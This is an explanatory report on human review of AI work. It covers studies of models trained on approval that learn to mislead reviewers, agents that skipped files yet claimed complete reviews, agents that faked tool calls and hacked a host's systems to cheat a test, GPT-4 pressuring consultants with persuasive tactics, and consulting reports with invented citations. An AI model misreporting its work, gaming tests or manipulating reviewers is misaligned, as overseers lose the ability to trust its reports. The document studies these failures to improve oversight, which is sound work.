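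Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how training small models on approval affects the people who review their work. They asked people to judge work the models had produced before and after the training. The reading task used 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They saw a long passage, two possible answers to a question about it, and a model's argument for one of the answers, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and could run tests on it. The researchers did not tell participants which version of a model had produced the work.

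| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, general-purpose reward model | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | 30% | 48% |

After training, the models were hardly better at either task, but reviewers approved their work more often. The reviewers put in at least as much effort as before. They still used the full three minutes on the reading questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

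Wen and colleagues looked at how the wrong answers persuaded people. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself, in one case defending one answer at the start and the other by the end. After training, it argued consistently and supported its wrong answers with invented statistics or selected quotations. Training had removed the contradictions, which are one of the few clues available to someone who only reads a document through.

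The programs became harder to read rather than more polished, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely on their own simple tests. Faulty programs from the trained model could pass all of those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's, but did better on the few that the reviewer wrote. Training for approval can therefore produce smooth prose or any other feature that exploits the way reviewers check the work.

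*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) casts doubt on how ordinary this training was. Its review of the code found that the reading passages were cut so short during training that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the passage at all, so it could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded, and the model being trained could not learn to answer correctly.

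Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general-purpose reward model. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after the original training. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement came from supplying the full passages. They also found that training on the programming task had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which might explain some of the dense code.

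They did not repeat the study with human reviewers, and they retrained only one of the three versions. The original reviewers did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, and that result still stands. The doubt is whether a competent developer's training would produce such models. Wen and colleagues defended the missing passages as realistic, because human raters with limited time do not read long sources either.

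Both sides may be right about different situations. Approval training seems to reward correct answers when raters can see whether an answer is correct, and answers that sound correct when they can't. A manager who reads the battery report and approves it without opening a source is in much the same position as that reward model, and the manager's approval would teach a model very little about accuracy.

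*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that two small Llama models became more indifferent to whether their statements were true after approval training. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people chose between pieces of text, and the experimenter then secretly swapped some of their choices. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. If raters don't notice when they are credited with the opposite preference, many of their ratings probably reflect passing impressions more than settled judgements.

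Random rating errors of this kind do limited damage. In experiments with reward models, Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the ratings before the reward signal fell by half. A shared preference for confident, polished-looking text could do more damage, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out as the number of ratings grows. Replacing human raters with AI reviewers would not necessarily remove this bias, since style can sway AI reviewers too.

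## Checking how the agent did the work

Checking the battery report's sources takes more than four hours, so a reviewer may look for a quicker way to judge it, such as examining how the agent produced it. The reviewer can read the trace, which records the agent's actions, or the short summary that agents usually write when they finish. The reviewer can also ask the agent questions, as a manager might ask a junior analyst where a number came from.

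Asking how the work was done often works with a junior analyst, who remembers doing it and will probably admit to skipping the regulator's website. An agent's summary and answers come from the same model that wrote the report, and they can be as fluent and as wrong as the report itself. A trace of the agent's steps is better evidence because software records much of it automatically, but a reviewer still has to read it.

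### Reading the trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find an agent's errors from its trace. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser. Its trace contains a plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

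In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once, so they had to leave each one and come back to it. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, they ended up with the wrong result in:

- one of nine attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket
- five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site
- ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

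In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two people noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which listed three added items when the basket contained two.

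These counts combine the agent's mistakes with people's failure to fix them, so they are not detection rates. But they fit what participants did. Many found the trace wordy and repetitive. Some looked only at the final answer, or opened the trace only if the answer seemed odd. One saw that the agent was using an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

The researchers then designed three shorter displays and made examples of each by hand. Participants judged finished answers, with the full trace still available beside the display.

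| Display | Contents | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

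The specification looks best, but each display had its own three tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. People also spent longer on the specification and went back to the full trace more often, which may explain some of its advantage.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Participants who accepted a wrong answer most often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". The flowchart, which showed the process most prominently, had the lowest score on wrong answers.

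A sensible plan can still produce a wrong answer. For the battery report, a flowchart might read "open the regulator's statistics, copy the battery count, calculate growth". The flowchart would look the same whether the agent copied 14,000 or 41,000. Reading the plan can reveal a missing step, and one participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer of a hiking trail had children. But mistakes in carrying out a step show up only in the details, which summaries leave out.

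A trace also encourages reviewers to follow the agent's steps. One participant complained that people could check those steps but not the other sources the agent might have used. Others accepted wrong answers because they saw supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. Neither check would reveal the battery report's missing fire rule if the agent had never searched for regulations.

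### A better display and more misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it showed the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong, and people had about five minutes for each.

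| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The paper gives the overall accuracy as 73% without the new interface and 77% with it, and the counts in the first two rows follow from its averages. The new interface led to two more correct judgements out of 48, but both were on answers that were right, so it did not help people catch any more errors.

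The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. For accuracy, g was 0.18, a very small effect. People who recognised a wrong answer did so faster with the new interface (g = −0.65), but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no real difference. Across all answers, the saving was only 12 seconds.

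When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface than with the ordinary trace (g = 0.85). With the ordinary trace, people were less confident when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one, so their doubts were a useful warning. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases. If that happened in an office, a manager who asked for a second opinion only on reports she felt unsure about could miss faulty ones.

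The green ticks may be partly responsible. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that a column of ticks reassured people. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still received one.

The confidence result is fragile because it rests on 11 judgements for each display, some of them by the same people, and its interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. The interval for accuracy, −0.52 to 0.94, is consistent with either moderate harm or a large improvement. Studies this small are better for learning how reviewers go wrong than for estimating how often they do. The tasks were also small enough for many participants to redo in the browser, unlike a ten-page market report, which nobody could redo in five minutes. This may have hidden a difference between the displays.

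### Agents that claim to have read everything

Several participants wondered whether the agent had searched thoroughly, but they had no easy way to check. Agents often describe what they covered in their final message. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such statements are true.

They gave agents five jobs, each of which required reading a large set of files and writing a one-page brief. The smallest jobs, a security audit of a billing service and a review of computing infrastructure, had 100 files each. The largest, a plan for a software team's next round of work, had 519. Every set fit in the memory of each commercial model. They told the agents to report how they had scoped the review, and nothing in the prompts encouraged cheating. Twelve models attempted each job 20 times, except for three jobs that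 Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

The researchers checked the records of each agent's actions to see which files it had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. Another model then compared each agent's report with the list of opened files. The files also contained planted errors, such as a disabled fraud alarm.

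| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% | 32% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 36% | 58% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 19% | 42% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13% | 77% |

Of the runs that skipped files, 80.4% produced a misleading report, meaning one that claimed full coverage or didn't mention the skipped files. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. In the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no less likely to produce misleading reports than smaller ones.

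Some of the false claims were specific. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 mathematical proofs and reported reading all 240 in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules of a payments service and that this was "not a sample". It had skipped 46 of them, including the one with the planted error it missed.

Other reports were misleading but contained no false statements. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true. But compiling a file does not require reading it, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules.

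These figures suggest that an agent's claim to have reviewed every file is unreliable. Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 409 others. Even if they had claimed a complete review in all 366, only 47% of their claims would have been true.

The right-hand column of the table is harder to interpret because it pools easy and hard jobs. Agents that claimed a complete review missed planted errors at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file, but differences in job difficulty may explain some of that gap. The honest reports also had a high miss rate, because many of them came from the proof-checking job, where the errors were hardest to find. Readers of those reports could at least see that the review was incomplete. In one, the agent named the 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its review, so a reviewer would know where to start.

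Dividing the reading among several agents improved coverage. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required the main agent to delegate work to subagents or forbade it. Requiring delegation raised the share of planted errors reported from 50% to 70% and cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The remaining incomplete reviews were more often misleading (94%, up from 81%), but misleading reports still fell from 46% of the total to about 30%.

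The study probably overstates how often agents mislead people in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough reading tedious, partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus. Agents may do much better on a short task with six attachments. But Smyth and colleagues also cite evidence from outside tests, an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes where agents acted against their users' wishes or interests.

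Training on human approval may encourage misleading reports, since raters who don't check the record may prefer a report that claims full coverage to one that admits gaps. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation. OpenAI tried to correct an earlier model's false claims by giving models impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still produced misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete runs.

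### What a trace can settle

A statement about which files an agent opened is unusually easy to check, because a program can compare it with the log. The reviewer of the battery report could list the pages the agent opened and compare them with the report's 20 references. Any reference the agent never opened should go first in the source check. The comparison takes minutes and doesn't require anyone to judge whether the agent's process was reasonable.

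An agent may open a file without checking it. Of the runs that opened every file, about one in six covered less than half of the text. Agents also missed errors in passages they had seen. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, some runs restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified the proof. The model seems to have described a likely argument instead of the one in the proof. A battery analyst agent could make the same mistake with an unusual statistic, and its log would show only that it had opened the right page.

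The log also has to come from software that the agent cannot alter, because a log that an agent writes about itself is only another kind of self-report. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had expected someone to inspect the record. Nothing suggests that office agents commonly fake tool calls.

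### Asking the model whether it is sure

A reviewer who doubts the sales forecast could challenge the agent. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when BCG consultants challenged GPT-4. The consultants had to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, according to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and looked closely at 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's answers.

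Those consultants were part of a larger group, which Stackpole (2026) puts at 244 in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?* counts 132 attempts at validation. If both counts are right, about 70% of the whole group never challenged GPT-4 in the chat, although some may have checked its figures elsewhere. For anyone relying on human review, that may matter more than how the model replied to those who did challenge it.

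The researchers sorted the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. Appeals to credibility included apologising for an error while calling it minor, or blaming the user for not supplying data. Appeals to logic included new comparisons and precise-looking figures that supported the original conclusion. Appeals to emotion included praising the user and writing about what "we" had found.

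According to Walsh, GPT-4 first defended its recommendation with more statistics. If the consultant persisted, it apologised and offered flattery and reassurance without changing its conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of all three appeals. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes the model giving people large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested, which could overwhelm them into overriding their own judgement.

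Large amounts of information do seem to persuade people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other people across 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts, apparently because they could supply more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length. The conversations were about opinions and charitable donations, and people had no draft to check. But a reviewer who asks one question and gets back three new tables faces a similar imbalance, and each table contains new claims that somebody should verify.

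The consultants' logs are weaker evidence that challenging a model backfires. Consultants weren't randomly assigned to push back or accept the answer, and they may have pushed hardest where the model was least likely to change its answer. A list of tactics also can't distinguish manipulation from explanation. A model asked to justify a figure should reply with more data, and a model defending a correct answer would use many of the same appeals to logic. The number of tactics in a reply also doesn't indicate whether the consultant gave in.

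Downes, a commentator on learning technology, objects that the researchers studied a model from 2023 and that the business case may have had no correct answer. The second objection may be wrong, because the logs appear to come from the consulting experiment in which people with GPT-4 were right less often than people without it, and the researchers scored one answer to that task as correct. Both studies involved the same firm, the same model and some of the same researchers, and about the same number of people had GPT-4 in each.

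The age of the model is a more serious problem, because tests on other models have found nearly the opposite behaviour. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers disputed 15 models' correct answers about the climate. All 15 abandoned a significant share of those answers, mostly at the first objection. Illingworth then tried three false climate claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, and one of the three models gave way. In the University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, researchers tested seven models and found that they yielded to such pressure.

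These tests do not show that newer models have stopped defending wrong answers. They challenged correct answers with bad arguments, whereas the consultants were questioning a model that was often wrong. The tests also used short factual claims, which are easier to withdraw than a recommendation built on pages of analysis. A model that gives up correct answers in these tests might still defend a wrong recommendation.

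A reviewer learns something from challenging a model only if the model backs down more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose 10% of a report's figures are wrong, and under pressure the model withdraws 60% of the wrong figures and 40% of the correct ones. A withdrawn figure would have a 14% chance of being wrong, and a defended figure would have a 7% chance. The reviewer would have learned very little and might have replaced several correct figures with wrong ones.

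Randazzo and his co-authors recommend checking facts outside the chat. The reviewer can still ask in the chat where to look, such as which page of the regulator's report contains the battery count or which formula is behind the growth rate. If the model gives the wrong page, the reviewer will find out on opening it.

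## What people who check AI work report

An AI company's logs don't show whether people check facts outside the chat, so researchers have to ask them. The answers help explain why people check or don't, but the figures depend heavily on who answered and on the wording of the question.

### How much people say they check

For *How people check Claude's work* (2026), Anthropic interviewed people who had registered for a course on using AI at its Claude Academy. A Claude-based interviewer asked them to describe recent work and how they had checked it. Of the 129 people who started the interview, only 94 finished, but Anthropic analysed all the transcripts. It found that 51% of participants had compared Claude's output with something outside the conversation, such as a source document, their own data, a test, a colleague or another AI. Anthropic had expected most people to describe a read-through,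 but fewer did than it expected, especially for technical tasks.

This suggests that the drop in visible fact-checking in Anthropic's usage logs could partly reflect checks people made elsewhere. But it doesn't mean that half of all AI work gets a source check, because people chose which piece of work to describe. Asking a second AI also counted as an external check, though it may make the same mistakes as the first.

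The participants were also unusual. They were unpaid volunteers who wanted to get better at using AI, and about two-thirds of those who answered a survey question about how often they used it said every day. They described their habits to the company whose product they were checking, which may have encouraged flattering answers. A language model sorted the accounts into themes, and a person reviewed at least 10% of each theme. Anthropic does not claim that the findings apply to AI users in general.

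For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues invited 315 staff at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, to complete a questionnaire, and analysed 126 responses. Of the respondents, 56 used tools such as ChatGPT for clinical documents at least once a week. The survey asked what percentage of AI text they checked "line by line against the source information" before using it in a patient's record. The average answer was 70%.

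Given that average and the spread of the answers, at most 14 of the 56 regular users can have answered 100%. At least three-quarters of the 56 therefore report leaving some AI text unchecked.

That is far more than in Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues' *The Work AI Index 2026*, which surveyed 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia who work mainly on computers. In that survey, 39% of workers, and 32% of those in healthcare, said they sometimes deliver AI-assisted work that they haven't fully checked. The wording probably explains some of the gap. A doctor who reads a referral letter through and corrects two sentences may feel she has fully checked it, even though she hasn't compared it line by line with the patient's record.

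The index is better known for its claim that 69% of AI users admit to "botshitting", its term for passing on AI work that they haven't verified, don't understand or couldn't defend. But the 69% also includes people who use AI tools their employer hasn't approved, or who have blamed AI for their own mistakes. Neither necessarily involves skipping a review, so the 39% is a better guide to how many people skip one.

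### Trust, past errors and selective checking

Among the Romanian hospital's regular users, those who trusted AI text more tended to check less of it. The correlation was −0.31, where −1 would mean that people with more trust always checked less. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.53 to −0.06, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or almost absent.

Some of that correlation is built into the questionnaire, because two of the five statements used to measure trust were about checking. One was about whether people would trust an AI-drafted discharge summary after a brief read-through, and the other was about whether AI text needs word-by-word checking. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because people who check less find fewer errors and so have less reason to lose trust.

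Of the 56 users, 36 had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety. They reported checking 74% of the AI text they used, compared with 64% for users who had never found one. This difference may exist because finding a serious error makes people more careful, or because careful people are more likely to find errors.

Stoiacovici and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the unchecked 30%. Clinicians may be complacent, relying on the tools more than their accuracy justifies. Or experienced users may concentrate on the passages where they expect mistakes and skim the rest. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it doesn't show that unchecked text went into the record unchanged.

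The regular users' other answers suggest that they probably don't trust the AI blindly. Their average trust score was 44 out of 100, and 73% were concerned about factual errors. But people can worry about errors and still check the wrong passages. It might be sensible for clinicians to verify every drug dose and skim the standard closing paragraph, but researchers would have to count the errors in the passages clinicians skipped to find out whether they choose well what to check.

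Checking only selected passages is a poor way to find omissions, because a missing penicillin allergy, for example, leaves no suspicious passage to select. Stoiacovici and colleagues recommend checking letters and summaries against the record specifically for omissions. Anthropic's participants seem to recognise the difficulty. They rated their confidence in judging whether an answer was complete at 3.5 out of 5, slightly below their confidence in judging whether it was correct (3.7) or knowing when to verify it (3.9).

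Anthropic's interviews also included 18 substantial accounts of missed errors, and half of the people who gave these accounts said the error had changed how they work. Some now make Claude quote its source before it offers an analysis. Others approve each step of a long task instead of reviewing only the final result, or have several agents check different parts of the work.

Anthropic did not measure whether these changes help reviewers catch more errors, though they sound sensible. Half of 18 is only nine people. People also remember dramatic failures more easily than minor ones, and they can describe only the missed errors they later discovered.

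### Drafts from colleagues

Many people also have to deal with AI drafts from colleagues. Researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp coined the word *workslop* for AI-generated work that looks polished but has little substance. In August and September 2025, they surveyed 1,150 US adults who described themselves as desk workers, giving them the definition but not the word. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 40% had encountered such work in the past month, and they reported spending an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes on each case.

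The recipients decided what counted as workslop. They had to judge that a document was poor and guess that an AI had written it, so some examples may have been bad memos written by people. A convincing report with a wrong figure would not have counted if nobody noticed the mistake. The survey therefore measures how often people feel AI work has wasted their time, not how often errors get past them.

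BetterUp sells leadership coaching, so it benefits when employers worry about how their staff work together. The researchers also used respondents' salaries to estimate the cost at $186 a month, or more than $9 million a year for a large organisation. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* repeated the $9 million figure in June 2026, but that figure is still based on people's memories of how long the cases took.

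Of the respondents who used AI at work, 18% admitted sending AI content that was unhelpful, low-effort or low-quality, while 40% reported receiving it. The senders may still be answering honestly, since one person can send a bad report to ten colleagues, and many senders probably think their work is fine.

A 2026 staff survey at JetBrains provides a check from a company that sells software development tools, including AI coding tools, but not coaching. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) report that 55% of the 299 employees who answered the question had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. The share was higher among team leads (73%) than among other staff (50%). The question covered all suspected AI material, good or bad, so the 55% doesn't measure workslop.

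The surveys produce very different estimates of the time involved, mainly because they asked about different things.

| Source | Who answered | What the time covers | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workslop survey, from Axios | US desk workers | Dealing with one piece of poor AI work | 1 hour 56 minutes |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Staff of one software company | Colleagues' suspected AI material | 1.6 hours a week |
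| Hinds and colleagues | Computer-based workers in three countries | Cleaning up after one problem with AI-assisted work | 19 to 23 minutes |
| Hinds and colleagues | The same workers | Supervising AI output | 2.2 hours a week |

Dealing with a workslop case took at least five times as long as one of the index's clean-ups. But 77% of workers in the index had corrected or redone AI-assisted work in the past month, so its clean-ups probably include many small fixes. The two-hour figure more likely reflects cases that annoyed people enough to remember. The index also has a commercial sponsor. Glean, whose institute produced it, sells an AI platform that gives models access to company information, and the index lists missing company information as a major cause of the extra work.

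### Lack of expertise or lack of time

Of the 62 Anthropic participants who named a barrier to checking, more mentioned a lack of subject knowledge than anything else. Some people without technical training said that Claude had led them through software projects in which they could not tell good code from bad. Anthropic had expected participants to name time pressure as the main barrier.

Reviewers in New Zealand described "content creators" who use AI to produce reports, sometimes on subjects they don't know, and send them to experts for approval (Tate and Yang, 2026). A creator can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and the expert then spends hours correcting it. When there is too much to check, reviewers sometimes "let it go". *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* draws on an industry panel that Tate and Yang held for business students and on their conversations with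 organisations.

Tate and Yang say that creators used to do about 80% of the work on a document and reviewers 20%, and that AI has reversed those shares. The shares can reverse without each report taking longer to review. If a report used to take eight hours to write and two to review, cutting the writing time to half an hour would make the same two-hour review 80% of the work. The reviewer's workload grows because more reports arrive. Two hours is barely enough to read 50 pages at an ordinary pace, and checking the sources in a report of that length would take more than 20 hours at the rate estimated for the battery report.

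The article also reports burnout and high turnover among expert reviewers, who may be replaced by junior staff more willing to approve AI text. It gives no sample size or turnover figures, so it is useful mainly as a description of how review can fail. The JetBrains survey's results are less negative, but they concern working with AI, not reviewing colleagues' documents. Among technical staff who used coding agents, 51% said the agents reduced their mental load and 31% said the agents increased it.

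The two accounts can both be right because they describe people in different positions. Anthropic's participants were mostly checking work they had requested themselves, and AI had let some of them attempt tasks outside their field. Tate and Yang's reviewers had the job because they were experts, but other people controlled how much work reached them. Recruitment may have widened the difference, since someone with 30 reports waiting is unlikely to volunteer for an unpaid interview.

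Time can also partly make up for a lack of expertise. One of Anthropic's participants watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's advice. If the same person had faced a deadline that afternoon, they might have named time as the barrier to checking it.

The Romanian survey had no question about why respondents left text unchecked. Their answers could have helped settle the matter, because they were trained professionals using AI for their own documents.

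Employers' priorities may also matter. According to Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable*, 74% of workers at organisations that measured only productivity admitted to at least one of the lapses behind the 69% figure, compared with 64% at organisations that also measured quality. This is only weak evidence that measuring quality leads to more careful review, because the lapses include using unapproved tools and companies that measure quality may differ in other ways.

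### Why surveys cannot measure detection

People can report the errors they found but not the ones they missed, and a detection rate requires both. Suppose two clinicians each remember finding six serious errors in AI drafts over the past year. If the first clinician's drafts contained six serious errors and the second's contained 60, their detection rates were 100% and 10%, but they would give the same answer to a survey.

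The share of people who have ever found an error, such as the Romanian survey's 64%, is hard to interpret. It could rise because the AI got worse, because people checked more carefully, or because they had used the tool for longer. The survey's figure for checking measures effort, but a clinician can compare every line with the source and still miss a wrong dose.

Asking people how well they review is not a reliable way to find out, since many of the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment seem to have overestimated their own reviewing. People can also misjudge how fast they work. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had worked faster.

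Researchers could learn more by combining a survey with an independent audit of the same people's documents. Stoiacovici and colleagues propose this for clinical records, to test whether clinicians who say they check more leave fewer errors and omissions in the final version.

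## Published failures and overloaded journals

Some errors that reviewers miss are found after publication. Since August 2025, academics, journalists and a company that sells AI-detection software have found invented or misused sources in reports from Deloitte, KPMG, PwC and other consulting firms. The best-documented case is from Australia, where the government released its correspondence with the consultants.

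### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later, the *Australian Financial Review* asked about references that a welfare academic had found suspicious. The references included two books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed.

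In a letter that the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte said it had used a ChatGPT-based tool, with DEWR's consent, to help analyse the welfare system's code. At the end of the project, staff also used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the report's citations. Deloitte called these last two tasks "publishing related", and they may have looked too clerical to need much checking. But completing a citation means supplying its missing details, and a language model may invent them.

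DEWR had a chance to catch the errors too. Three days before delivery, a member of its staff sent Deloitte a list of 12 problems, according to emails DEWR released. Nine were broken links in footnotes, and three concerned page numbers. Somebody had evidently tried the links, but the citations of Crawford's supposed books had none. The staff member described the list as "initial formatting issues", so other staff may have reviewed the substance.

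On the evening of the newspaper's enquiry, Deloitte told DEWR that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later, the newspaper asked about a quotation that the report attributed to a federal judge, whose name it misspelt. The quotation supposedly came from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. Deloitte had corrected the four sources in the original complaint, but its assurance about the rest of the report was wrong.

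DEWR also listed the references and checked them one at a time. The list for the final report has about 140 entries, and the checkers marked about a third of them for review. Many had small faults, such as a misspelt name or a wrong year, but for about 20 entries the checkers could not find the source.

Even this check was uneven, although DEWR's checkers knew that the references contained errors and were looking at nothing else. The report cited one Ombudsman's report five times, always with the wrong number. The checkers caught the mistake in three footnotes and marked the other two as accurate. They also accepted citations that placed the same law article in two different journals.

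The report had cited one of the invented Crawford books six times, for points on different pages. In the corrected version, Deloitte replaced all six citations with a single real chapter that Crawford had co-written. The chapter may support every one of those points, but the new footnotes don't show whether the consultants had read it when they wrote the report.

In September, Deloitte issued a corrected report after what it called a "comprehensive independent review" under its Chief Risk Officer. Deloitte said the findings and recommendations had not changed. A version with further corrections replaced that report in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

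Deloitte has given two accounts of the original review. In a September letter to the Department of Finance, it said staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. In an October letter of apology to DEWR, Deloitte (2025) said "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both accounts could be true if someone read the output through without comparing it with the sources. The firm had trained everyone on the team to make that comparison, so at least some of them seem not to have followed their training. DEWR's secretary later told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output (*Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report*, 2025).

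DEWR asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract, and the firm did so. Some reports give a much larger figure. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, an article about a Deloitte report in Canada, for example, puts the refund at US$290,000, roughly the value of the whole contract.

### Invented studies in a Canadian health plan

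The Canadian report, a 526-page health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, cost the province nearly C$1.6 million. The government published it in May 2025. Six months later, The Independent, a local news outlet, reported that at least four of the papers the report cited did not seem to exist.

The reporter found this out largely by asking the supposed authors. One citation named Martha MacLeod, a retired professor of nursing, as co-author of a study on the cost-effectiveness of keeping rural nurses in their jobs. MacLeod replied that her team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one. Another supposed author, Gail Tomblin Murphy, said she had worked with only three of the six co-authors listed with her.

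A third citation had a working link, but it led to an article on a different subject. Checking that the links worked, as DEWR's staff had done in Australia, would not have exposed the error. A reviewer would have had to read at least the title of the linked page.

Deloitte said it had not used AI to write the report, only "to support a small number of research citations", according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The firm stood by its recommendations and promised corrections. The health department also defended the plan, saying its long-term value lay in a forecasting model that the false citations did not affect.

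That may be right about the model, but the plan cited two of the invented papers to support claims that retention incentives and local recruitment save money. A government might well consider those claims before spending on either. They could still be true, but Deloitte would have to produce real evidence for them rather than just correct a footnote.

The province asked Deloitte to check its own citations. A resident complained to the province's accounting regulator, which decided it had no power to investigate. Brake (2026) explains in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* that the contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that is not a registered accounting firm, and that no member of the regulator had worked on the plan. Clients may associate the name Deloitte with audited accounts, but professional auditing rules did not apply to this report.

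### KPMG's case studies

In October 2025, KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report on how organisations around the world were using AI to serve customers. Its 45 citations were all given as evidence for case studies of particular companies or public bodies. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, found the report through an automated search. Its staff then tried to trace each citation and judge whether the source supported the case study. They published the results in *Chasing the Hallucinations*.

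GPTZero presents its verdicts on the citations and on their support in separate tables. Combining them gives these counts.

| Citation | Number | Source supports the claim | Supports part of it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate or nearly so | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Real source with a wrong title or other details | 28 | 11 | 5 | 12 |
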